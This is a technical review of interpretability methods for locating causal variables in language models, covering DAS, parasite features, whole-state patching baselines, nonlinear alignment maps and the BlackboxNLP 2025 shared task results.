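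Suppose the values along u are between 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and between −1.1 and −0.9 for the other. Along s, all inputs are between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output changes when the value goes above 2 or below −2. A swap moves the activation along s by λ times the difference along u. Between classes, the move has to be as large as 2.5 for some inputs and the difference along u is at least 1.8, so λ must exceed about 1.4. Within a class, the move must be less than 1.5 and the difference along u is at most 0.2, so λ must be below 7.5. With λ = 2, every swap gives the intended result, even though u and s are unrelated. A rotation that gives the two directions equal weight can't do this, because it reaches at most 1.6 along s, which is below the threshold of 2.

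Sutter and colleagues also prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, mainly that the classes lie far enough apart along u to make up for the lack of amplification.

The proof treats a swap within a class as correct if it leaves the output unchanged. This criterion matches the proposed algorithm only if the unpatched network already gives that algorithm's answers. The theorem therefore applies better to a model that already solves the task than to one that doesn't. It also shows only that a parasitic map exists, not that a search will find it.

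### Subject gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues tested whether searches do find such maps by inventing a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They trained alignment maps on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested them on 50 others. When both subjects in a pair had the same gender, the goal was to leave the verb's probability unchanged.

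Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotated the hidden state, applied a general linear map to the first two coordinates and swapped the first one. This gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers, and more than an ordinary rotation did. A researcher who looked only at the effect of the swap could conclude that Pythia-1B has a variable linking gender to verb number.

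The more flexible map didn't always outperform a rotation. Sutter and colleagues measured the logarithm of the factor by which the swap raised the odds of the intended verb, so a score of 2.5 means the odds rose about twelvefold. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53. Restricting the search to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent this kind of error.

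They found a similar link in a sentiment task with Llama-3.1-8B. Using sentences like "The concert was impressive and rewarding", they trained a map that used the noun's topic, entertainment or food, to control whether the model judged the sentiment positive or negative. On new words, swapping between topics multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other label by about 37. But swaps within a topic also changed the odds, so the map didn't fully reproduce the invented rule linking topic to sentiment.

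### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry in addition is harder to dismiss than the gender rule, which nobody would propose as an explanation, because carrying is part of a sensible algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of two-digit additions correctly, so it might add the ones digits, store whether the result exceeds 9, and use that carry to adjust the tens digit.

Suppose the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source problem is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If a component stores the carry, swapping in its value from the source problem should change the base answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find such a component. Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs of problems and tested it on 1,000 others. At layer 20, the swap was highly successful.

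They then examined the plane spanned by the map's first two coordinates. For each of a set of points spread evenly across the plane, they moved a random test problem's activation to that point within the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the activation moved far enough at right angles to the line between the clusters. The plane for gender and verb number had the same structure.

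For comparison, they made the same map for ordinary singular/plural agreement between subject and verb. In that map, each cluster lay in the region that produced its own verb form, so moving from one cluster to the other also changed the verb.

The location of the clusters is better evidence than the right angle between the directions. A linear map can change angles by stretching the plane, so directions that are perpendicular in the learned coordinates needn't be perpendicular in the network. But stretching can't move the two clusters out of the region where the answer stays the same. So copying both coordinates from the source should usually leave the answer at 91, while copying only the first changes it to 81. The successful swap works because it copies only one of the two coordinates.

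Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Nearly half of all two-digit additions need a carry, so deleting the only copy of it should reduce accuracy much more. The ablation is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on this plane, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a backup copy of the carry elsewhere. The random planes are also a weak control, because they may contain much less of the activation.

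In a more convincing test, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9, instead of 10, whenever the carry changed. The swap succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible addition algorithm adds 7 to the answer because of a carry, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the carry in the expected way.

The experiments show that this feature isn't evidence of a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, though the model may still store one at another site or in a nonlinear code. They also give reason for caution about the earlier results in Olmo-3-7B, where linear probes could read the carry but DAS couldn't swap it. A more flexible map might have produced a high score there without revealing how the model adds.

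### Telling a created link from a shared subspace

A shared subspace and a parasite feature can look alike because, in both cases, a swap aimed at one variable has an effect that seems to involve another. In a shared subspace, the network itself encodes several variables in the same directions, and later layers read them from there. The intervention creates the link between variables in a parasite feature, and those variables may have completely separate directions.

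Suppose a network's state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the network reads it. The second is −0.4 for every singular subject, and the network chooses a plural verb when this coordinate is positive and a singular verb otherwise. Replacing the component of "man" along (1, 1)/√2 with that of "woman" changes the state from (−1, −0.4) to (0, 0.6), so the network chooses a plural verb even though both subjects are singular.

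| Experiment | Magnitude code | Gender and verb number |
|---|---|---|
| Change B, or the gender, in the input | the decoded B changes | the verb stays singular |
| Swap one direction | A and B both take their source values | the verb becomes plural |
| Swap every dimension involved | the same, as there is only one | the verb stays singular |
| Replace every dimension with its average | the decoder can recover neither variable | the verb stays singular |

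The most direct test is to change the variable in the input and see whether the activation moves along the part of the direction that affects the output. In the IOI circuit, changing the name order moves the activation this way in the residual stream but hardly at all in the layer-8 MLP. In the gender example, replacing "man" with "woman" doesn't move the activation towards a plural verb. If a network uses two variables and represents both in one subspace, changing either one in the input should move the activation within that subspace, though the effect may depend on the other variable.

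A model's behaviour is enough to rule out an absurd rule, such as one in which gender determines verb number, because English models don't choose plural verbs for women. In the carry task, the model gives correct answers whether or not it uses the proposed variable, so behaviour can't show which is the case. The term "causally unrelated" is also hardest to apply to this task, because Sutter and colleagues define it only informally and a carry is related to adding 10 in a way that gender isn't related to verb number. The claim that the learned carry feature is parasitic therefore depends on the measurements inside the model.

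Patching a larger subspace can distinguish cases that look alike when only one direction is patched. In the sign code, where x = AB and y = A, patching y alone can flip the decoded B, which looks parasitic, but patching x and y together always transfers B. In the carry plane, patching the larger subspace should transfer almost nothing.

The two problems can also occur together. If rotations fail because variables share a subspace through a nonlinear code, a researcher may reasonably try a more flexible map. But a more flexible map can also more easily connect a direction that reveals the variable with one that merely changes the output. If the new map succeeds, IIA can't show whether it found the variable's true code or created a link that the network doesn't use.

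## When a learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state

Swapping a subspace can create the effect it is meant to measure, so a DAS score needs a baseline. One candidate is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a site from the source run. It involves no training, so it can only transfer what the network computed at that site.

In published experiments, patching a learned subspace often has a larger effect than copying the whole state that contains it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammar tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". It uses the same log-odds measure as the gender and verb experiments. In a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the average score was 5.82 for DAS and 2.44 for copying the whole state, so the patches raised the odds of the source's answer by factors of about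 340 and 11. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single trained DAS direction scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) argues that when a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the excess comes largely from the training objective rather than from the direction isolating the variable more cleanly. Cleaner isolation could increase the effect by leaving out other information from the source that works against the variable of interest.

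### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, w the gradient of z with respect to the state, and Δ = h_s − h_b the difference between the source and base states. To first order, copying the whole state changes z by wᵀΔ. Patching along a unit vector d moves the state by (dᵀΔ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular unit vectors d₁, …, d_n. Their separate patches add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

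e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(d_n) = wᵀΔ

Patching a subspace therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state if and only if patching the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction. This is true regardless of how the subspace was chosen. The result is exact if everything after the patch is linear, and an approximation otherwise.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The variable changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends on both coordinates.

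| Patched | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the gradient, (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between them, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Its complement, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

Patching the best direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, but it doesn't isolate the variable better. The input never changes the second coordinate, so there is no second variable for the direction to exclude. The patch itself moves that coordinate by 0.354, and patching the complement as well would undo that change.

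The possible excess grows with the angle θ between w and Δ. For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 at 45° and 3.38 at 80°. At 90°, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying a single direction can still have one, as with the dormant directions in the previous section.

A single direction is usually chosen for many pairs at once, which can lower its maximum average effect. Suppose one pair changes only the first coordinate by 1 and its output depends only on that coordinate, while a second pair does the same with the second coordinate. Copying the whole state has an average effect of 1, but copying along any single direction in the plane has an average effect of ½.

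### Which direction each objective selects

Tanyel and Ayvaz classify methods by how their training objective treats the effect of the patch. An effect-seeking objective keeps improving as the effect grows. A target-aimed objective is best at a chosen effect size, and a representation-only objective doesn't use the effect at all. In the example above, they select these directions:

| Objective | Examples | Direction selected | Effect |
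|---|---|---|---|
| Effect-seeking | DAS trained with cross-entropy or a logit difference | (0.924, 0.383) | 1.207 |
| Target-aimed | DAS trained with a squared error from the whole-state effect | (1, 0) or (1, 1)/√2 | 1 |
| Representation-only | difference between class averages | (1, 0) | 1 |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, is −log p, where p is the probability of the source's answer after the patch. It reaches zero only when p is 1. If the unpatched network gives "are" a probability of 80% on the source input, a direction whose patch gives it 99% has a lower loss than one whose patch reproduces the 80%. Training therefore favours directions that make the answer more probable than the unpatched network does on the source input.

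Choosing a target determines the size of the effect but not the direction. In the example, squared error can't distinguish the direction along which the variable changes from the direction the output depends on.

### Effects just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks involving grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI, in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the last layer's output at the final position. Only a normalization and the output matrix follow it, so copying the whole state there reproduces the source run's answer exactly. The resulting change in z is T, the total effect of the input.

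At the readout, DAS was trained with four objectives from the same random starting directions. In 1,124 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, some single direction reliably exceeded T on the test pairs. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 T across models. With a squared error aimed at T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. An objective that matches the source run's next-word probabilities gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 T. The fourth objective, which maximized the average effect, exceeded T in nearly every case where this was possible.

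The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output depends on was 79.7°, so most of the change was irrelevant to the answer. In thirteen of the models, this angle predicted the largest effect of a single direction before any DAS training, with a median error of 2.1–5.6%. Gemma-2-9B was the exception because it limits the size of its final logits, so the first-order account fits it less well.

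A second experiment tested the idea that DAS leaves out an opposing variable. In the agreement tasks from CausalGym, the subject can change from "minister" to "senators", so a whole-state patch transfers both a new noun and a new number. If the new noun counteracted the effect of the new number, DAS could have a larger effect by leaving the noun out. But on pairs that changed only the number, DAS had a median effect of 1.20–2.14 T, compared with 1.17–2.09 T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This is strong evidence against that explanation for these tasks, though the experiment can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

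Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either, since a direction that overshoots on every input also overshoots on new ones. On sentence templates absent from the training data, DAS still exceeded T in all thirteen models tested on the IOI task with two names. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, but mostly because no single direction reliably exceeded T on those sentences.

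Using more dimensions can make the problem worse. On an IOI task with twenty names, single directions had a median effect of 0.15–0.23 T, but with sixteen dimensions, the effect of DAS exceeded T in every case.

Accuracy scores such as IIA show only some of this excess, because they can't rise further once every answer is right. At the readout, whole-state patching is exactly as accurate as the unpatched network on the source inputs. In 555 of the 1,103 cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T, the network patched with DAS gave the source's correct answer significantly more often than the unpatched network did when run on the source inputs. Wu and colleagues write that a higher IIA gives more confidence in the causal model as a stand-in for the network. That inference is much weaker when IIA is higher than the network's own accuracy.

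### Effects inside the network

Earlier in the network, information can bypass a patched site through other positions, so copying the whole state there may not produce T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of this copying, G, at each combination of layer and part of the sentence in six models with up to about a billion parameters. They also trained one direction per site.

DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (about 90%), by a median of 0.14 T. A stronger reference, G*, allows for sites that matter mainly in combination. It is either the effect of copying the whole state at the site alone or the effect the site adds when one other part of the sentence is also patched, whichever was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites.

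At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect although whole-state patching had no reliable positive effect even in its best context. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was larger than 0.43 T. A researcher who looked only at the DAS scores could attribute a function to these sites on weak evidence.

Much of the excess depends on changes in attention. An activation supplies content for attention heads to copy, but also affects how much they attend to its position. To separate these two routes, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Across sites, whole-state patching lost 10% of its total effect, while DAS lost 39% of its total effect and 58% of its excess over G. At the 4,300 sites just mentioned, DAS lost 75% of its effect. Learned directions can therefore work by increasing attention to a position that the network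 would otherwise largely ignore.

The first-order account also doesn't fully capture the effects of attention. At 4,894 sites, DAS had a larger effect than the maximum the account predicts for a single direction, and freezing attention removed 85% of DAS's effect at those sites. The addition rule explains why a subspace can have a larger effect than the whole state inside the network, but it doesn't reliably limit how much larger that effect can be.

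The objective mattered here too. Training with a squared error aimed at G gave effects close to G, as expected, while the same loss aimed at T gave effects a median of 0.09 T above G. The difference between class averages is more informative because it is computed without using the effect of a patch, and it also came close to G on the tasks where Tanyel and Ayvaz could compare them. A direction that simply follows the change in the state usually has about the same effect as the whole state. The large excess appears when training pushes the output towards the source's answer.

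### The CausalGym ranking revisited

Arora and colleagues reported that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features", but suspected that its access to the model's outputs during training explained much of its lead. They tested this with control tasks that replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS scored 9.95 on the real tasks and a linear probe scored 3.42. After they subtracted the control scores, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79.

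Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with whole-state patching instead. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this in five models, the score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98% on those tasks, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. The coding error had lowered the scores of some simpler methods, but it didn't explain DAS's lead.

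The comparison supports one of the original conclusions about how models work. In sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a suitable next word. Arora and colleagues inferred that Pythia-1B moves this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching had its largest effects along the same path.

But DAS also overstated the role of "No". At layers 6 to 8, intervening on the DAS subspace at "No" had an effect of 1.1–1.4 T, while copying the whole state had an effect of at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. By these layers, the model had apparently moved most of the information to later words.

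The sentiment result is less certain. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated Tigges and colleagues' experiment on the same model, the direction scored 114.7%. The 95% band ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%, so the data are consistent with no excess. The original code also trained the direction by patching only the adjective but tested it by patching every position, so the result is a poor test of what the objective does.

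### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect, e:

1. Measure G*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same site in its best context. At the readout, this is T.
2. Report the ratio e/G*. If it is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the learned direction and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If e is reliably above zero but G* isn't, don't treat e as evidence that the network uses the site.

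They also recommend measuring e again with attention frozen. At one site, the check takes at most five patched runs for each test pair.

In their main example, the input to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each source input replaces both the adjective and the verb with words of the opposite sentiment. Effects are averaged over 100 test pairs and expressed as multiples of T.

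| Site | DAS effect, e | Whole-state effect, G* | e/G* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The evidence supports only a small role for "cherished" at layer 10, although the DAS score alone suggests that this site carries most of the sentiment that determines the answer. The first step gives a whole-state effect of only 0.10 T, and the second gives a ratio of 8.5 (interval 7.8 to 9.3). The third step doesn't apply, because G* is reliably above zero. With attention frozen, the DAS effect falls to 0.09 T, so almost all of it depends on changed attention.

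The learned direction also has most of its effect when patched from negative reviews into positive ones. In the first of three training runs, patches from positive reviews into negative ones moved the answer by only 0.03 T. We would expect a direction that simply encoded sentiment to work both ways.

### What the check can't establish

The check compares only effect sizes, so it doesn't establish whether a direction belongs to the variable. The misleading direction in the previous section's linear network passes with a ratio of exactly one. The residual-stream direction for name position in the IOI circuit fails, although independent evidence links it to the Name Movers. Intervening on that direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while intervening on the whole state removed 123.6%.

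Passing the check doesn't rule out a shared subspace either. The magnitude code x = 3A + B has only one dimension, so swapping it copies the whole state and the ratio is one, even though the swap replaces both variables. In the sign code, where x = AB and y = A, patching x has the same effect as copying both coordinates whenever the base and source have the same A. On those pairs, the claim that x encodes B on its own would pass the check.

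An excess also does not prove that several variables share the subspace. In the example with Δ = (1, 0), the excess is 0.207 even though only one variable changes and it has its own axis.

Whole-state patching is also an imperfect reference inside the network, because its effect still depends on the rest of the base run. In Pythia-410M, copying the states of only the adjective and verb at one layer produced 121.7% of T, more than replacing the entire input. G* accounts for one other part of the sentence, but misses effects that need three or more parts together, or earlier tokens within a part.

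A more serious problem arises when the inputs differ in several variables. Suppose a network stores p and q on separate axes and outputs p − q, and both variables are 1 higher in every source input than in the base input. Copying the whole state leaves the output unchanged, while patching p alone raises it by 1. A researcher following the third step would not count this as evidence that the network uses the site, although the network does use p there.

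Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output. That is a good reason to use whole-state patching to measure how much a change of input affects the answer through a site. It is a weaker reason to deny that the network computes with one of the variables, because two real contributions can cancel. Pairs that change only p avoid this problem, but researchers must know which other variables affect the output to construct them.

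## Nonlinear alignment maps as a remedy, and their limits

When no linear subspace holds one variable alone, a researcher can use a nonlinear alignment map to give each variable its own coordinate, swap the coordinate for one variable, and then invert the map. This works on both toy codes. But with the same flexibility, a researcher can also find variables that the network doesn't use, and there is no agreed way to decide how flexible a map should be.

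### Separating the variables in the toy codes

In the magnitude code, the map sends x to the pair (A, B), just as the decoder does, and the inverse is x = 3A + B. Suppose the base is (+1, +1), so x = 4, and the source is (−1, −1), so x = −4. Replacing the base's B with the source's gives (+1, −1), which the inverse turns into x = 2. This swap gives the predicted result for all sixteen pairs of base and source, while copying x does so for only eight.

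An alignment map has to be invertible on every activation, not only on these four, and a continuous invertible map can't turn one dimension into two. It therefore needs a spare dimension z, which is 0 for every input. Let g be a smooth curve that gives the right value of B at x = −4, −2, 2 and 4. The map first adds g(x) to z, then subtracts the new z from x:

(x, 0) → (x, B) → (3A, B)

Swapping B and then undoing the two steps gives x = 3A + B with the source's B and returns z to 0, so the patched state matches one that a real input produces. Researchers use reversible residual networks (RevNets) as learned nonlinear maps, and these networks consist of similar steps with trained functions in place of g.

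For the sign code, where x = AB and y = A, mapping (x, y) to (y, xy) is enough, because the result equals (A, B). Swapping the second coordinate of the result then changes only B.

If a network stores A and B on separate axes and outputs B, a researcher might still suspect that it first computes the product P = AB and then multiplies P by A. The map from (A, B) to (AB, A) is the inverse of the previous map. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and mapping back makes the network output the source's P times the base's A, as the hypothesis predicts, for all sixteen base-source pairs. But the network stores B directly and never needs the product. A check for unnatural activations wouldn't reveal the error, because real inputs produce every patched state.

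*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a similar example in which the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. One system stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer. A nonlinear map re-expresses it as an algorithm that compares each pair separately. Setting one of that algorithm's variables can mean fixing one stored value and replacing the rule that computes the other. The paper defines implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so whether this system implements the algorithm depends on the class.

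### Why an unrestricted map can align any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. With no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
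3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to match each of the algorithm's variables to a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

"Perfectly" here means that the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention whose swapped values come from real inputs.

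The proof constructs the map as a kind of lookup table. Since the natural activations are countable, the map can number them so that no two share a number in any coordinate. In a layer with two coordinates, for example, it could send input 7 to (7, 7) and input 12 to (12, 12). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Swapping the first coordinate of input 12 into a run on input 7 gives (12, 7). No input produces this pair, so the inverse map can send it anywhere. Because the pair identifies both inputs, it determines the algorithm's prediction, and the inverse sends it to an activation that makes the network give that prediction. There are always enough such activations, because if one activation clearly produces an answer, those close to it do too.

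This construction uses almost nothing about how the network computes its answers. The map can be built using only information about which activations lead to which outputs.

The assumptions are fairly reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a model has many more possible outputs than dimensions, but this seems rare in practice. The fifth excludes networks that can't do the task. A more important limitation is that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, not that training on a finite dataset would find it or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

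### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such maps in practice. In their first task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons compared two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the two comparisons. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, which removed this evidence about location. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, although guessing would be right about half the time.

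A second task gives stronger evidence because Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm to train into each network. The input contains six objects in three consecutive pairs, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair also matches. One algorithm combines the middle pair with each outer pair using "and", then joins the two results with "or". The other combines the two outer pairs using "or", then joins the result with the middle pair using "and". The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there. They then tested both algorithms on each network.

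| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" conditions, then "or" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the algorithms |
| One "or" condition, then "and" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, and the RevNet didn't. Each network might also encode some of the other algorithm's variables, but near-perfect scores for both algorithms would still not show which one the network uses.

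The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet a RevNet aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training made these small models' activations less varied and so harder for the map to use. If IIA measured whether a model uses the algorithm, the untrained models should have scored poorly.

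In the largest model, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. An eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every stage, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

For one algorithm in the equality task, which stores the first of the four objects unchanged, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. The RevNet scored over 99% on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The network being analyzed seems to preserve the required information, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million. The RevNet was probably too small to learn the complicated map that the theorem requires.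 So a finite RevNet is a restricted map too, but its limits depend on its size and training rather than on a hypothesis about how the network encodes variables.

### The choice between two errors

A restricted map can miss a variable that the network uses, as linear maps did in the small recurrent networks that repeat sequences, but a sufficiently flexible map can find one that the network doesn't use, as in the untrained Pythia models. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. A failed linear search and a successful nonlinear one are both weak evidence on their own, and they often occur together because researchers usually try nonlinear maps after a linear search fails.

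Linear maps may miss few variables in language models in practice. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* stated that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. Curved codes such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku are only partial exceptions, because a linear subspace can contain the whole curve. But most studies have searched only with linear methods, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

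### Fixing the class of maps in advance

The simplest way to avoid the dilemma is to choose the class of maps before the experiment. The usual argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily read information that is linearly decodable. This is plausible for networks whose layers begin with matrix multiplications, though a layer could still decode a variable nonlinearly. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they compare brain activity with computational models, and they disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

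The experiments on networks with a known algorithm support linear maps, and so does the finding that linear scores followed Pythia's performance. Sutter and colleagues say the Pythia result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify this intuition. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task.

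Restricting the map to linear functions also doesn't prevent every false link. In their later paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues found spurious features with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One could respond by limiting how much a map can stretch activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit for a different purpose, defining a network's representations through linear maps that can't lengthen any vector.

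In the earlier formula for swapping one coordinate of a linear map, such a limit would keep both r and w from being longer than one. Since rᵀw = 1, they would have to be the same unit vector, which gives ordinary DAS. The limit would prevent a map from amplifying a small difference into a large effect, but it would still allow the errors that ordinary DAS can make, such as the misleading direction in the IOI circuit's unused MLP.

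Using a fixed class of alignment maps also makes some conclusions circular. If a researcher allows only linear maps, a high score can't show that a nonlinear account would be worse. Comparing several classes avoids this, but the researcher then has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

### Penalising complexity

Researchers faced the same decision with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network itself doesn't compute. Some compared the probe's score with its score on a control task that had arbitrary answers, as *CausalGym* later did for interventions. Others reported accuracy at each level of probe complexity, or combined accuracy and complexity in one measure, the length of the shortest description of the data. None of these proposals settled the debate.

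The complexity of an alignment map is somewhat informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a one-layer RevNet was enough after training, but near-perfect alignment before training required a deeper one. Preferring simple maps also correctly favors B over the product AB in the toy network that stores A and B separately. Both reach an IIA of 100%, but B needs no map.

The same preference is less helpful with the sign code, where B needs a nonlinear map. A complexity penalty would correctly favour AB as the variable with its own axis, but it couldn't show whether the network later decodes B. A penalty can therefore rank rival descriptions of a network, but it doesn't determine how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence.

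### Testing on unseen kinds of input

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. In the main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the training and test sets. The RevNet could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, but it still aligned it perfectly with the trained model, where a linear map also scored reasonably well.

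This is the best evidence for any of the three proposals, because the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But the test covers only one algorithm and one model size, and it doesn't include the small trained models that failed to learn IOI.

The test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, not just be new. In the equality task, the test inputs were new random vectors, and the RevNet still reached over 80% on an untrained network. The researcher therefore has to guess which regularities the map might have learned, such as the identity of particular names, and remove them from the test.

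Even a well-chosen test can't expose every error. The map that finds the product AB in a network that doesn't compute it is exact for every combination of A and B, so no new input would make it fail. Parasite features use real differences between inputs, so they can also generalize to new words, as the link between a noun's topic and sentiment did.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examines which inputs an alignment is faithful on and trains a classifier to predict this for new inputs. This could reveal a group of inputs on which the proposed algorithm fails, which an average IIA can hide, but it wouldn't help with a false alignment that succeeds on every input.

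*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement between causal models from the location of their variables in a network. Even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, locating the variables also requires an alignment that assigns each one its own block of the network's variables. An invertible map can regroup those blocks while preserving the agreement, as the two descriptions of the toy network illustrate.

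In the paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues similarly conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature, even with linear maps or rotations. They favour expressive maps combined with rigorous checks, whereas the 2025 paper suggested linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear code. The later advice seems better when a linear search has already failed, but the conclusion then depends heavily on how good the checks are.

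### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition to locate causal variables in language models, including how nonlinear methods perform on larger models. The competition used the benchmark from *MIB* (2025), whose linear baseline is DAS trained with cross-entropy on pairs of inputs.

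One team entered two extensions of DAS. The "nonlinear" method adds an MLP during training. The simpler "orthogonal" method passes the features only through tanh, which squashes numbers into the range −1 to 1. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers and test sets, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Variable | Model | Linear DAS | Orthogonal | Nonlinear | Whole state |
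|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | Llama-3.1-8B | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | Llama-3.1-8B | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | Llama-3.1-8B | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) | 47 (57) |
| Position of the right choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1-8B | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) | 77 (100) |
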